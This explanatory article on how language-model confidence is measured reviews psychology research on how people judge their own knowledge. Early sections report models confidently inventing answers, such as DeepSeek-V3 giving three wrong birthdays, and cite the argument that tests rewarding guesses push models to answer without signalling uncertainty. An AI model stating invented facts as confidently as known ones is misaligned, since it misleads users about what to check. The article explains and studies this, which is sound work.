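# Can more deliberation improve a language model's monitoring of its own knowledge?

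## What does it mean for a model to monitor its own knowledge, and how is it measured?

Metacognition is judging and controlling one's own thinking, such as noticing that one doesn't know an answer and looking it up. Psychologists have studied it in people for decades. Since about 2023, researchers have applied the idea, and many of the psychologists' measurements, to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models can state falsehoods as confidently as facts, so a reliable signal of which is which would show users what to check. A model might give a better signal if it reasoned for longer before reporting its confidence, or if its developers trained it to report its confidence accurately. Whether either method works depends on what the report is based on and what counts as an improvement.

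In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

The model may have had no internal signal that distinguished a remembered date from an invented one, or it may have had such a signal and answered anyway. Psychologists would call the first a failure of monitoring, which is judging the state of one's own knowledge, and the second a failure of control, which is acting on that judgment by answering, looking something up or declining to answer (also called abstention). The terms come from Nelson and Narens (1990), who in *Metamemory* compared monitoring to listening to the process of remembering through a telephone handset,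 and control to speaking to it. Koriat (2007), in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, gives the example of a student who keeps track of how the reading and memorizing are going while preparing for an exam.

A wrong answer alone does not show whether a model failed to detect a gap in its knowledge or detected it and answered anyway. Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know". Guessing a birthday, with a one-in-365 chance of being right, therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who optimize for such tests end up with models that guess. Such a model could answer every question even if it monitored its own knowledge perfectly.

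Other tests do penalize errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions from business, law, health and other fields, subtracts points for wrong answers but not for refusals. In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the most right answers, at 68%, while Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate. Of the questions Gemini didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer to only 4% and declined or partly answered the rest. This rate measures control rather than monitoring, since a model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero without monitoring anything.

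### Where a confidence can come from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The process is the same whether a person's birthday appeared a thousand times in the training text or never, and no step requires checking whether the model has learned it. A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model writes in the same way before its final answer. This reasoning can change the answer because every new token depends on all the text before it. Reasoning models are trained to write long chains of thought that explore, check and backtrack.

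The obvious way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. The model's stated confidence is its reply, which may be a number such as 80% or a phrase such as "fairly sure". The model generates this reply the same way it generates any other text, and the reply tends to be coarse. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) cites a finding that over 78% of stated confidences on a scale from 0 to 100 fall on three round numbers.

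Token probability avoids the asking. The model has already computed a probability for each token of its answer, and Cacioli takes the average of their logarithms over the $L$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(t_i \mid t_{<i}).$$

This gives a finely graded number, but it measures the probability of a particular wording. If a true answer has five natural phrasings, they split the probability, and each may look unlikely. Cacioli calls it a measure of fluency, meaning roughly how readily the model produced the answer. Later training can also distort it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training on human feedback made the answer probabilities of OpenAI's GPT-4 less accurate. A variant called P(True) shows the model its own finished answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the token "true".

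Repeated sampling needs only the model's answers. Researchers ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. The question about Kalai's birthday would score low, since three attempts produced three different dates. But a model can also repeat the same mistake. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, drew three extra answers to each of 99 trivia questions. All three matched the original answer in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and in two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight.

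The last method uses a model's activations, the numbers that each of its layers produces as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these activations, using answers already marked right or wrong, to predict whether an answer is right. The common linear form computes $\sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h}+b)$, which is a weighted sum of the activations $\mathbf{h}$ plus a constant $b$, converted to a value between 0 and 1. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained such probes on five open models and found them more accurate than the same models' stated confidence on factual, logical and mathematical questions. This shows that the activations carry information about correctness, but not that the model uses it, because the researcher extracted it with the help of marked answers.

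Different methods of measuring a model's confidence give different results. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, report that token probabilities usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. In the small test by Meyer and colleagues, stated confidence did very well, far better than agreement among samples. P(True) averaged 0.78 for DeepSeek, much too low given that 91% of answers were right, but it was reasonably close for Claude. A claim that some treatment improves "the model's confidence" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies how confidence was measured.

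### Before the reasoning and after it

It also matters when the report comes. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, a paper on training models to report confidence, write the two cases as different probabilities. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the chain of thought, $\hat{y}$ the answer, and $c$ equal 1 if the answer is right. A report made before any reasoning can estimate only

$$P(c=1 \mid x),$$

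the chance that the model will get this question right. A report made afterwards can estimate

$$P(c=1 \mid x, z, \hat{y}),$$

the chance that this particular answer, reached by this particular reasoning, is right.

Suppose a model attempts one hard algebra problem ten times and succeeds six times. Before each attempt, the best probability of success it can report is 0.6, because nothing yet distinguishes one attempt from another. After an attempt, a good report would be lower if the work contained a slip, and higher if the model had checked its result by substitution.

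An improvement from before to after is therefore what one should expect of any competent judge, and it need not mean that the model has become better at judging. It has more to judge from. Kale compared the two reports on the same questions, in models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found the later one more accurate in nearly every setting. The gains were mostly modest and were largest in mathematics, where the working has most to reveal. (Kale calls the early report a "feeling of knowing" and the later one a "judgment of learning". In Nelson and Narens the second phrase means a prediction of future recall, and a rating given to a finished answer is simply retrospective confidence.)

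### Scoring ten answers

Confidence can be good in two separate ways. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. Discrimination, which psychologists often call metacognitive sensitivity, is the tendency to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

The usual score for calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the $n$ answers into bins by confidence (0.8 to 0.9, 0.9 to 1.0 and so on), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

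$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

A calibration error of zero is perfect. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better.

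Two hypothetical models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. All ten answers fall into one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so the ECE is 0. All 24 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. Model B gives each right answer a confidence of 0.95 and each wrong one 0.85. The right answer has the higher confidence in all 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 1. But confidence is 0.05 below the accuracy of 1 for the six right answers and 0.85 above the accuracy of 0 for the four wrong ones, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37.

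| | Confidence if right | Confidence if wrong | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Model B | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Model B, relabelled | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Model A has the better ECE and a slightly better Brier score. Yet for someone with time to check only four answers, model A's confidence scores would give no clue about which to check, while model B's would lead to every error. The last row of the table shows why model A's defect is more serious. Anyone who has seen a sample of model B's marked answers can read its 0.95 as "right" and its 0.85 as "wrong", which removes the calibration error. Relabelling can't help model A in this way because it gives every answer the same confidence.

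Correcting the average is routine. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o obscure multiple-choice questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. They divided the model's raw scores for the four options by 4.1, a constant fitted on separate questions. This made the model's extreme probabilities less extreme and brought the ECE to 0.046. A correction of this kind changes the order of the answers little or not at all when there are four options, and the AUROC stayed at 0.90.

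Model A has real counterparts too. One training method that Finlay and colleagues tried on a 30-billion-parameter model gave an ECE of 0.023, close to perfect, but an AUROC of 0.508, close to chance. The model had in effect learned only its average accuracy. "Better monitoring" therefore has to mean better discrimination as well as a corrected average. If longer reasoning raises all of a model's confidences together, or training lowers them all by a fifth, the ECE may improve or worsen, depending on where they started, but the wrong answers are no easier to pick out.

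Good discrimination also doesn't guarantee good decisions. When Kumaran and colleagues added a fifth option, to abstain, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. If it had answered the same number of questions but chosen those where its answer had the highest token probability, an AUROC of 0.90 would have put its accuracy above 80%. The comparison is rough because the prompt with the abstain option also warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did. Still, the gap suggests that GPT-4o failed to use a good deal of the available information about correctness when deciding whether to abstain.

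One weakness of AUROC, as Servajean and Servajean (2026) point out in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, is that it depends on how well a model does the task itself, because clearer evidence behind an answer makes that answer easier to rate. They recommend a measure from psychology, the ratio meta-d′/d′, which compares the model's confidence ratings with those an ideal judge would give on the same evidence. This ratio suits tasks with two possible responses. For open questions, Cacioli instead measures the share of uncertainty about whether an answer is right that the model's confidence removes. With token probability as the measure of confidence, that share ranged from 15% to 30% on trivia questions across four small open models. The most accurate of the four had the least informative confidence, although accuracy and informativeness were unrelated on a second set of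 questions.

All these scores also assume that the answers were graded correctly. When the grader marks a right answer wrong, the result looks the same as overconfidence. Cacioli had earlier reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was, without exception across the models. But the automatic grader had missed 53% of one model's right answers because it handled long sentences poorly, and the strict pattern disappeared once Cacioli corrected the labels.

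### Inference or access

A good score doesn't show how the model arrived at its confidence. One hypothesis is that the model infers its confidence from cues, as psychologists believe people largely do. A cue is any feature of the question, the answer or the act of answering that one can use to judge one's own knowledge, such as an unfamiliar name, a request for an exact date, or an answer that came readily. The other hypothesis is that the model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that is not available to an observer with the same text and the same records of its past performance. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) defines introspection similarly, as knowledge that originates in internal states and that outsiders cannot access.

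The two overlap when a model makes an inference from evidence that a reader of the finished text lacks. How readily an answer came is one such cue, and a model that drew on its own token probabilities would be using evidence of this kind. Most other cues are available to anyone who reads the question.

Nelson and Narens advised treating people's reports about their own minds like the image in a telescope of unknown quality, as data to explain rather than a direct view of the object. The same advice applies to models, though a report inferred from cues can still be accurate. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in a training text appear there exactly once, a model that has just learned from that text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Because rare facts are riskier, a model that lowered its confidence for every unfamiliar name would get a respectable AUROC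 without consulting what it has stored, and so would an outsider who applied the same rule. Unfamiliar names that the training text happened to cover at length can separate the two kinds of report, because confidence based on the name alone would be too low, while confidence based on what the model has stored would not.

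## How do people judge what they know?

Research on human memory started from the access hypothesis. People who can't recall a name or other answer often feel sure that it is in their memory. Psychologists call this a feeling of knowing. When the feeling is strongest, the name seems to be on the tip of the tongue. In *The Feeling of Knowing*, Koriat (2000) stresses that people seem to sense the missing name directly, with no impression of working out that it must be there.

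### Hart's memory monitor

Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested whether the feeling of knowing is accurate. Participants tried to answer questions, judged whether they would recognize each answer they had failed to recall, and then took a recognition test. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 participants, the judgments predicted fairly well which of those answers they would recognize. Many later studies had similar results. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, extended the procedure to two new kinds of test and described the accuracy usually found as above chance but far from perfect.

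Hart's explanation was that a monitor detects whether an item is in storage, separately from the process that retrieves it. Such a monitor would save people from searching for what they never learned and from relearning what they already know. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares it to a computer disk's directory, which lists file names so that one can check whether a file exists without opening it.

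Above-chance accuracy alone can't show that people have a monitor that reads their memory directly. It seemed to support the monitor because people who can't produce an answer appear to have nothing else to go on, but they usually recall something. Someone may feel that they know the capital of Sweden because they can recall the capital of Denmark, and they will often be right.

Koriat also found a flaw in the procedure. Suppose participants are asked which tiny principality lies between France and Spain. When someone answers "Andorra", the experimenter moves on without learning how sure that person was. Only someone who gives a wrong answer, such as "Liechtenstein", is asked for a feeling of knowing, and the request reveals that the answer was wrong. The procedure makes sense only if people who are right already know that they are right.

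### What comes to mind

Koriat proposed that the feeling of knowing is a by-product of trying to retrieve the answer. In this accessibility model, a question starts a search of memory, and the search brings up fragments, such as a first letter, a related name or a sense that the word means something pleasant. Some fragments are right and some are wrong. The person can't directly tell which, so the feeling of knowing grows with the total,

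$$T = C + W,$$

where $C$ is the number of correct fragments and $W$ the number of wrong ones. It also grows with the ease with which they come. A question that brings nothing to mind produces a feeling of not knowing.

Koriat explains why the feeling of knowing is usually accurate by appealing to memory rather than monitoring. Information a person has stored is more likely to yield right fragments than wrong ones, so differences in $T$ from one question to the next mostly reflect differences in $C$. When a question brings up mainly wrong fragments, the same process produces a strong but mistaken feeling of knowing.

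Koriat used strings of letters with almost no meaning in order to count the fragments people remembered. Thirty students each saw 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second each. After each string, they named the ink colors of words for 18 seconds, then reported as many of the letters as they could. Each correct letter earned a point, but any wrong letter cancelled the points for that string, which discouraged guessing. The students then estimated their chance of recognizing the string, from 0 to 100, and tried to pick it out of eight.

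| Letters reported | Average estimate | Strings recognized |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 12% |
| 1 | 21% | 53% |
| 2 | 40% | 51% |
| 3 | 64% | 70% |
| 4 | 88% | 90% |

Estimates and recognition both rose with the number of letters reported. But among strings with the same number of right letters, more wrong letters went with a higher estimate in 19 of 20 comparisons and with poorer recognition in 15 of 19. Twice, a student repeated the previous string and got all four letters wrong, and the estimates on those occasions averaged 90%. If the estimates came from detecting the correct string in memory, they should not rise when more wrong letters come to mind. They were still useful because 89% of the letters students reported were right.

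If the estimates contain nothing beyond the letters, an observer who knows only how many letters a student reported should predict recognition equally well. Koriat compared the two predictors with gamma, a measure of discrimination that is common in this field. It considers every pair of a recognized and an unrecognized string, leaves out ties, and computes

$$\gamma=\frac{N_{+}-N_{-}}{N_{+}+N_{-}},$$

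where $N_{+}$ is the number of pairs in which the recognized string had the higher rating and $N_{-}$ the number in which it had the lower one. Zero is chance and 1 is perfect. Without ties, gamma is twice the AUROC minus 1.

Koriat split the students' estimates into high and low, and their average gamma was 0.55. The letter count, split into two or fewer and three or more, had an average gamma of 0.58. In a second experiment, with 24 students and five-letter strings, the average gamma was 0.47 for the estimates and 0.56 for the letter count. Koriat also reports that in the first experiment the letter count classified 72% of the strings correctly and the estimates 61%. This comparison is less fair because splitting each student's estimates at the median counts about half of them as predictions of failure, although more than half of the students recognized over 70% of the strings.

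Students' estimates were slightly higher when their letters were right. When they reported four letters, their estimates averaged 88.6 if all four were right and 82.0 if any was wrong. A defender of direct access could take this as evidence of Hart's monitor, but Koriat attributes it to how easily the letters came to mind. In the second experiment, students tended to start reporting sooner when their letters were right, and for the same number of letters they gave higher estimates after a quick start (43.1) than after a slow one (38.8). Ease could therefore explain the small effect of accuracy, but these correlations don't prove that it does.

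A third experiment tested partial knowledge of a word's meaning instead of its letters. Koriat taught 24 students the Hebrew translations of 48 invented "Somali" words. Students who couldn't recall a translation could say whether it had a good or a bad connotation, or abstain. They put their chance of recognizing the word at 50% after a right judgment, 47% after a wrong one and 35% after abstaining. Offering a judgment raised the feeling of knowing, but whether it was right made almost no difference. In this experiment, the feeling also barely predicted recognition. Students recognized 60.6% of the words they had given above-median estimates and 57.3% of the others.

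In the first experiment, the 16 students with the best recognition had an average gamma of 0.67, and the other 14 averaged 0.40. Under the model, the better students may have had better fragments without being better at judging them. Koriat (1995), in *Our Knowledge of Our Own Knowledge*, describes accurate knowledge about what one knows as a by-product of accurate knowledge.

To test whether the result for letter strings carries over to facts, Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, sorted general-knowledge questions by how readily they prompted any answer, and separately by how often those answers were right. People felt more strongly that they knew the answer when a question readily prompted any answer, whether or not they could later recognize the correct one.

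### Familiar questions

In the accessibility model, a feeling of knowing arises only after a memory search has produced something. Lynne Reder argued that the feeling can come earlier, from the familiarity of the question. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) had people decide within about a second whether to recall the answer to an arithmetic problem or work it out. After practising a problem, people often chose to recall the answer to a new problem with the same numbers but a different operation, although they had never learned that answer. Reder and Ritter concluded that an early feeling of knowing does not depend on retrieving the answer.

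In *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, Schwartz and Metcalfe manipulated the question and the answer separately. Participants learned pairs of words and later tried to recall the second word when prompted with the first. Generating the second word instead of reading it improved recall, but didn't change the feeling of knowing for words they couldn't recall. Rating the pleasantness of the prompt beforehand increased the feeling of knowing without improving recall. These results are hard to reconcile with direct access, which predicts that a stronger memory should increase the feeling of knowing and a familiar prompt should not. In a third experiment, however, which used general-knowledge questions, exposure to the answer also increased the feeling of knowing. They saw problems with that design and ran a fourth experiment to fix them.

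Koriat replied that a familiar question may strengthen the feeling of knowing by bringing more to mind, in which case the familiarity and accessibility accounts describe the same process. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, later proposed that the two act at different stages. Familiarity affects the feeling first. If the question is familiar enough, the person searches memory, and what the search brings up then affects the feeling too. Someone asked about a completely unfamiliar name can therefore say "don't know" at once, without searching for the answer.

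### Predictions made during study

The same dispute arose over judgments of learning, the predictions of future recall that people make when they study. On the direct-access view, people directly detect the strength of the memory they have just formed. Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, argued that they instead use three kinds of cues. Intrinsic cues belong to the material, such as how closely the two words of a pair are related. Extrinsic cues belong to the conditions and methods of study, such as how often a person has seen the pair. Mnemonic cues come from the experience of learning, such as how easily the second word comes to mind. People can reason from beliefs about the material or the conditions ("I saw it twice, so I'll remember it"), but mnemonic cues usually affect judgments without deliberate reasoning.

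In four experiments, Koriat's participants studied word pairs and predicted how well they would recall them. The difficulty of a pair affected predictions and recall to a similar degree. Repeating the whole list, repeating a pair within the list, and showing a pair for longer all affected recall more than predictions. If people read memory strength directly, they should notice a gain from repetition as readily as a gain from easier material.

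In a study by Carroll, Nelson and Kirwan, described by Koriat, participants studied related pairs until they had recalled them correctly twice, and unrelated pairs until they had done so eight times. They predicted that they would remember the related pairs better, but they later recalled the unrelated pairs better. Kornell, Rhodes and colleagues (2011) report in *The Ease of Processing Heuristic and the Stability Bias* that people making such predictions often ignore how long they will have to remember something and whether they will get to study it again.

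As Koriat's participants went through the same list again, they became underconfident, which made their calibration worse. But their discrimination improved, because their predictions better separated the pairs they would recall from those they would forget. Koriat attributes this improvement to a shift in cues. When people first see a list, they have little to go on except how hard each pair looks, but later they can draw on how the learning has gone.

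Koriat published further experiments in 2008 that show the underconfidence. Over four rounds of study and test, average predictions were 51%, 48%, 64% and 74%, while recall was 28%, 59%, 72% and 80%. Participants were much too confident in the first round and somewhat underconfident in every later one.

Those experiments mainly tested whether ease of learning is a useful cue to later recall. Koriat's rule, "easily learned, easily remembered", contradicts the proverb "easy come, easy go". Twenty students studied 60 randomly formed pairs of Hebrew words three times, taking as long as they liked over each pair. The random pairing removed most of the systematic differences in difficulty. Even so, the longer a student spent on a pair in the last round, the less likely the student was to recall it (the gamma correlation between study time and recall averaged −0.24).

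Thirty other students kept restudying only the pairs they had failed to recall, until they had recalled every pair. Seven minutes later, after a filler task, they recalled 79% of the pairs that had needed one or two presentations and 70% of those that had needed more. In the four-round experiment, students consistently predicted worse recall for the pairs they had taken longer to study. Study time was a mostly sound cue, and its gamma correlation with recall strengthened to −0.58 by the last round.

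### When ease misleads

An experimenter can show that people rely on a cue by changing the cue without affecting memory. Rhodes and Castel (2008) did this with font size in *Memory Predictions Are Influenced by Perceptual Information*. Participants studied words in large or small print and predicted whether they would remember each one. They were more confident about the large words, but font size had little effect on what they recalled. Ball et al. (2014) give the sizes as 48 and 18 points and report that the bias persisted over repeated rounds of study and test, and even when experimenters told participants that font size was unrelated to memory.

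The ease of finding an answer can also mislead people about their memory. Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998) had people answer general-knowledge questions and predict which of their answers they would be able to recall later, in a test without the questions to prompt them. The faster people found an answer, the surer they were that they would recall it, but their predictions were negatively correlated with their actual recall. One plausible reason is that a long search makes the episode more memorable. Speed is good evidence that a person knows a fact, but these participants treated it as evidence that they would recall the answer later without the question.

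In experiments published by Kelley and Lindsay in 1993, people read a list of answers before taking a general-knowledge test. They then gave those answers, including the plausible wrong ones, faster and more confidently. Koriat suggests that the faster recall may have raised their confidence. A wrong answer read ten minutes ago can come to mind as easily as a right answer known for years, so people can't tell them apart by ease alone.

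The Psychonomic Society's *I know this guy. But wait, what was his name?* describes two experiments by Pansky and Goldsmith in which people's confidence in an answer seemed to depend partly on how easily it came compared with their answers to earlier questions in the test. The same answer could therefore get a higher confidence rating after hard questions than after easy ones.

The experience of ease may not always be the cause. People may expect to remember large print because it feels easier to read, or because they believe large words are easier to remember. Blake and Castel (2018) describe this as a current debate, and tried to change participants' beliefs by telling them about research in favor of large fonts. Later work has found a small effect of font size on memory, so the belief is not completely false. Both explanations are versions of the cue-based account, because a person who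 relies on either a belief about fonts or a feeling of ease is making an inference rather than detecting the strength of a memory.

### Agreement among considerations

Koriat's later self-consistency model adds another cue, the agreement among a person's reasons. Someone choosing between two answers draws a few considerations from memory, such as associations, half-remembered facts and hunches, each of which favors one answer. The person chooses the answer with more support, and is more confident when the majority is larger.

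Suppose the question is whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, that 70% of the considerations in people's memories favor Sydney, and that each person draws three at random. The probability of choosing Sydney is

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784.$$

Of the people who choose Sydney, 44% find that all three considerations agree ($0.343/0.784$). Of those who correctly choose Canberra, only 12.5% do ($0.027/0.216$). So people who are wrong are more confident on average. For most questions the considerations favor the right answer, so the same process makes confidence a good guide to whether an answer is right.

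An experiment Koriat published in 1976 shows this reversal. Participants matched English antonyms with antonyms in unrelated languages and rated their answers. Koriat deliberately included many items on which people tend to prefer the wrong translation. Higher ratings went with right answers on items that participants mostly got right, but with wrong answers on items that they mostly got wrong. If people judged correctness directly, higher ratings would have gone with right answers on both kinds of item. Agreement among a language model's repeated answers can mislead in the same way.

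### Is there a separate self-evaluating process?

Thomas et al. (2012) described a general consensus that people infer their feelings of knowing from cues. The experiments are strong evidence that these judgments do not come solely from a monitor that reads the contents of memory independently of retrieval. If they did, wrong letters, familiar prompts and large print would not affect them, and repetition would affect them more than it does.

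A direct signal that contributes a little alongside the cues is harder to rule out. Koriat's letter count predicted recognition as well as the students' estimates did, but equal accuracy doesn't prove that the two carry the same information. They correlated at 0.59 in the second experiment, so the estimates may also reflect something else, which may or may not help predict recognition.

People also have evidence about their own knowledge that outsiders lack. Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986) point out that a person can draw on idiosyncratic information, which is lost when we predict their performance from other people's average. Someone who spent a year in Norway has good reason to expect to know its rivers, even if most people don't. When Koriat denies that people have privileged access, he means that they have no directory of what memory contains. They can still know more about their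 own knowledge than anyone else does, because they are inferring from better evidence.

Some researchers go further and argue that confidence comes from a partly separate process of self-evaluation. In a model that Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw published in 2017, this process uses evidence that only partly overlaps with the evidence behind the decision, and it also uses the decision itself as evidence. This would explain how people can notice a mistake as soon as they make it. If their confidence came only from the evidence that led to the choice, that evidence should still favor the choice. But the process still has to infer whether the answer is right, so evidence for Fleming and Daw's model would not be evidence for Hart's monitor.

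## Does thinking longer, or training, help people judge what they know?

If people judge their knowledge from cues, extra thought should help only when it turns up a better cue. Waiting is one very effective way to get one. Someone who has just studied the pair "ocean–candle" predicts rather poorly whether they will later recall "candle" when shown "ocean". The prediction is much more accurate if they first study other pairs and then see "ocean" alone before predicting. Nelson and Dunlosky reported this effect in 1991. Hughes, Taylor and Thomas (2018), in *Study techniques differentially influence the delayed judgment-of-learning accuracy of adolescent children*, cite a meta-analysis by Rhodes and Tauber in which gamma averaged 0.42 for immediate predictions and 0.77 for delayed ones. Leaving ties aside, this means people ranked a word they would remember above one they would forget 71% of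 the time when they predicted at once, and about 88% of the time when they waited.

### What a delay adds

Koriat and Ma'ayan (2005), in *The effects of encoding fluency and retrieval fluency on judgments of learning*, traced the improvement to a change in the cue people base their predictions on. They had 27 students study 90 pairs of Hebrew words at their own pace. About one second, one minute or three and a half minutes after studying a pair, the student saw the first word, tried for up to eight seconds to recall the second, and then predicted the chance of recalling it in the final test. The researchers timed the studying and the recall, and counted a failure to answer as eight seconds.

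| Delay | Correlation of prediction with study time | Correlation of prediction with recall time | Gamma between prediction and final recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | −0.35 | −0.11 | 0.43 |
| 1 minute | −0.19 | −0.69 | 0.59 |
| 3.5 minutes | −0.10 | −0.75 | 0.70 |

Immediately after studying, students could recall 99% of the words, so a successful recall was almost uninformative. The pairs did differ in how hard they had been to learn. At the longest delay, students could recall only 58%, and both the success and the speed of the attempt had become informative. In *When people's judgments of learning (JOLs) are extremely accurate*, Bui, Pyc and Bailey (2017) describe one explanation, that delayed predictions involve retrieval from longer-term memory, which the final test also requires.

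Koriat and Ma'ayan doubt that the students knew which cue was more valid at each delay. They suggest that people use whichever cue stands out most at the time. On this view, the students judged better because their situation had changed, not because they understood memory better.

The students also behaved as Koriat's accessibility model predicts. After a delay, they gave an average prediction of 74% when they had recalled the right word, 39% when they had recalled a wrong one and 14% when they had recalled nothing. So even a wrong word raised confidence, though less than a right one. Students also took longer to recall wrong words (4.1 seconds against 2.2), which may be how they partly told them apart. At the longest delay, recall time predicted final test results better than the students' own predictions did (a gamma of −0.87 against 0.70). In a second experiment, the two were about equal.

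The delay improved students' discrimination but made their average prediction less accurate. When students predicted at once, they expected to recall 63% of the words and recalled 62%. At the longest delay, they expected to recall 52% and recalled 60%.

Having a better cue doesn't necessarily stop people from using a bad one, either. *Do delayed judgements of learning reduce metamemory illusions?* (Luna, Martín-Luengo and Albuquerque, 2018) combined 28 experiments in which people studied words in large or small print. Delaying people's predictions of what they would remember reduced the effect of print size on those predictions but did not remove it.

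### Better judgment or changed memory?

Successfully recalling a word after a delay also strengthens memory for it. People give high predictions to the words they recall, and the practice makes those predictions more likely to come true. The words they fail to recall get low predictions and no boost to memory. Spellman and Bjork argued in 1992 that this is part of why delayed predictions are accurate.

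Kimball and Metcalfe tested the idea in 2003. Students made their predictions after seeing only the first word of each pair, and half of them then saw the complete pairs again for one second each. Gamma was 0.39 for students who saw the pairs again and 0.72 for those who did not. The second look mainly helped students remember words they had given low predictions. Kimball and Metcalfe concluded that delay affects memory but not monitoring.

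Their conclusion goes further than their result, because if an experimenter shows someone a forgotten answer after the prediction, even a prediction that correctly reflected a weak memory will turn out wrong. Koriat and Ma'ayan also examined words that students recalled before predicting, all of which got the practice. The faster students recalled one of these words after a delay, the higher their prediction and the more likely they were to recall it in the final test (the gamma correlation between recall time and final recall was about −0.5). Koriat and Ma'ayan conclude that a shift to better cues explains part of the improvement, so a change in memory may also contribute.

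In Kimball and Metcalfe's experiment, time alone seemed to do little to improve students' predictions. When students made delayed predictions with the complete pair in view, gamma was only 0.43, about the usual figure for immediate predictions. They had waited just as long, but they could see the answer and so had nothing to recall.

Even an immediate prediction of how well one will remember something can change how well one remembers it. The meta-analysis *Do Immediate Judgments of Learning Alter Memory Performance?*, with data from 15,079 adults, found that making such predictions improved memory slightly overall (by 0.22 standard deviations). The improvement was larger for related word pairs (0.44), while memory for unrelated pairs got slightly worse.

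### Chosen effort and forced effort

Effort is itself a cue, and it can raise or lower confidence. Koriat, Ma'ayan and Nussinson (2006), in *The Intricate Relationships Between Monitoring and Control in Metacognition*, explain this with the old question of whether people run because they are frightened or are frightened because they run. If fear causes running, someone who runs faster should end up less afraid, because they get further from the danger, but if running causes fear, they should end up more afraid.

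Koriat and colleagues report evidence that effort can make people either more or less sure that they know the material, in the same situation. When people decide to work harder toward a goal, the extra work should make them surer. When a difficult item forces the work on them, they take the effort as a sign of difficulty and become less sure.

Suppose ten of the thirty words on a vocabulary list count triple in an exam, so a student chooses to spend longer on them. The student will probably feel surer of those ten than of the other twenty. Among the ten, though, the student will feel least sure of the words that took longest to learn. More study time can therefore go with more confidence across the whole list, even though it goes with less confidence among words of equal value.

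Koriat and colleagues describe an experiment by Schwarz and others in which people recalled either six or twelve examples of their own assertive behavior. Those who recalled twelve had more evidence of being assertive, yet they rated themselves as less assertive than those who recalled six. Apparently they took the difficulty of finding twelve examples as a sign that they weren't very assertive.

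The effect of study time also depends on who sets it. In Koriat and Ma'ayan's first experiment, students controlled their own study time and predicted lower recall for the word pairs they had studied longer. In the second, the experimenters showed each pair for either 3 or 12 seconds. The longer time raised predicted recall from 51% to 58% and final recall from about 54% to 68%. The increase in predicted recall came almost entirely from delayed predictions rather than immediate ones. By then, students could notice that they recalled the 12-second words faster.

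Effort can also improve memory without improving judgment. Hughes and colleagues gave 85 children aged 11 and 12 a list of word pairs to study. One group then reread the pairs, and another thought of a linking word for each, such as "space" for "moon–galaxy". The children who found links later recognized 75% of the words, against 61% for those who reread, but they were no better at predicting which words they would remember (a gamma of 0.06, against 0.16). College students predicted better after finding links than after rereading. In both age groups, people who had practised recalling the words, with feedback, predicted better than those who had reread them.

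### Confidence while solving problems

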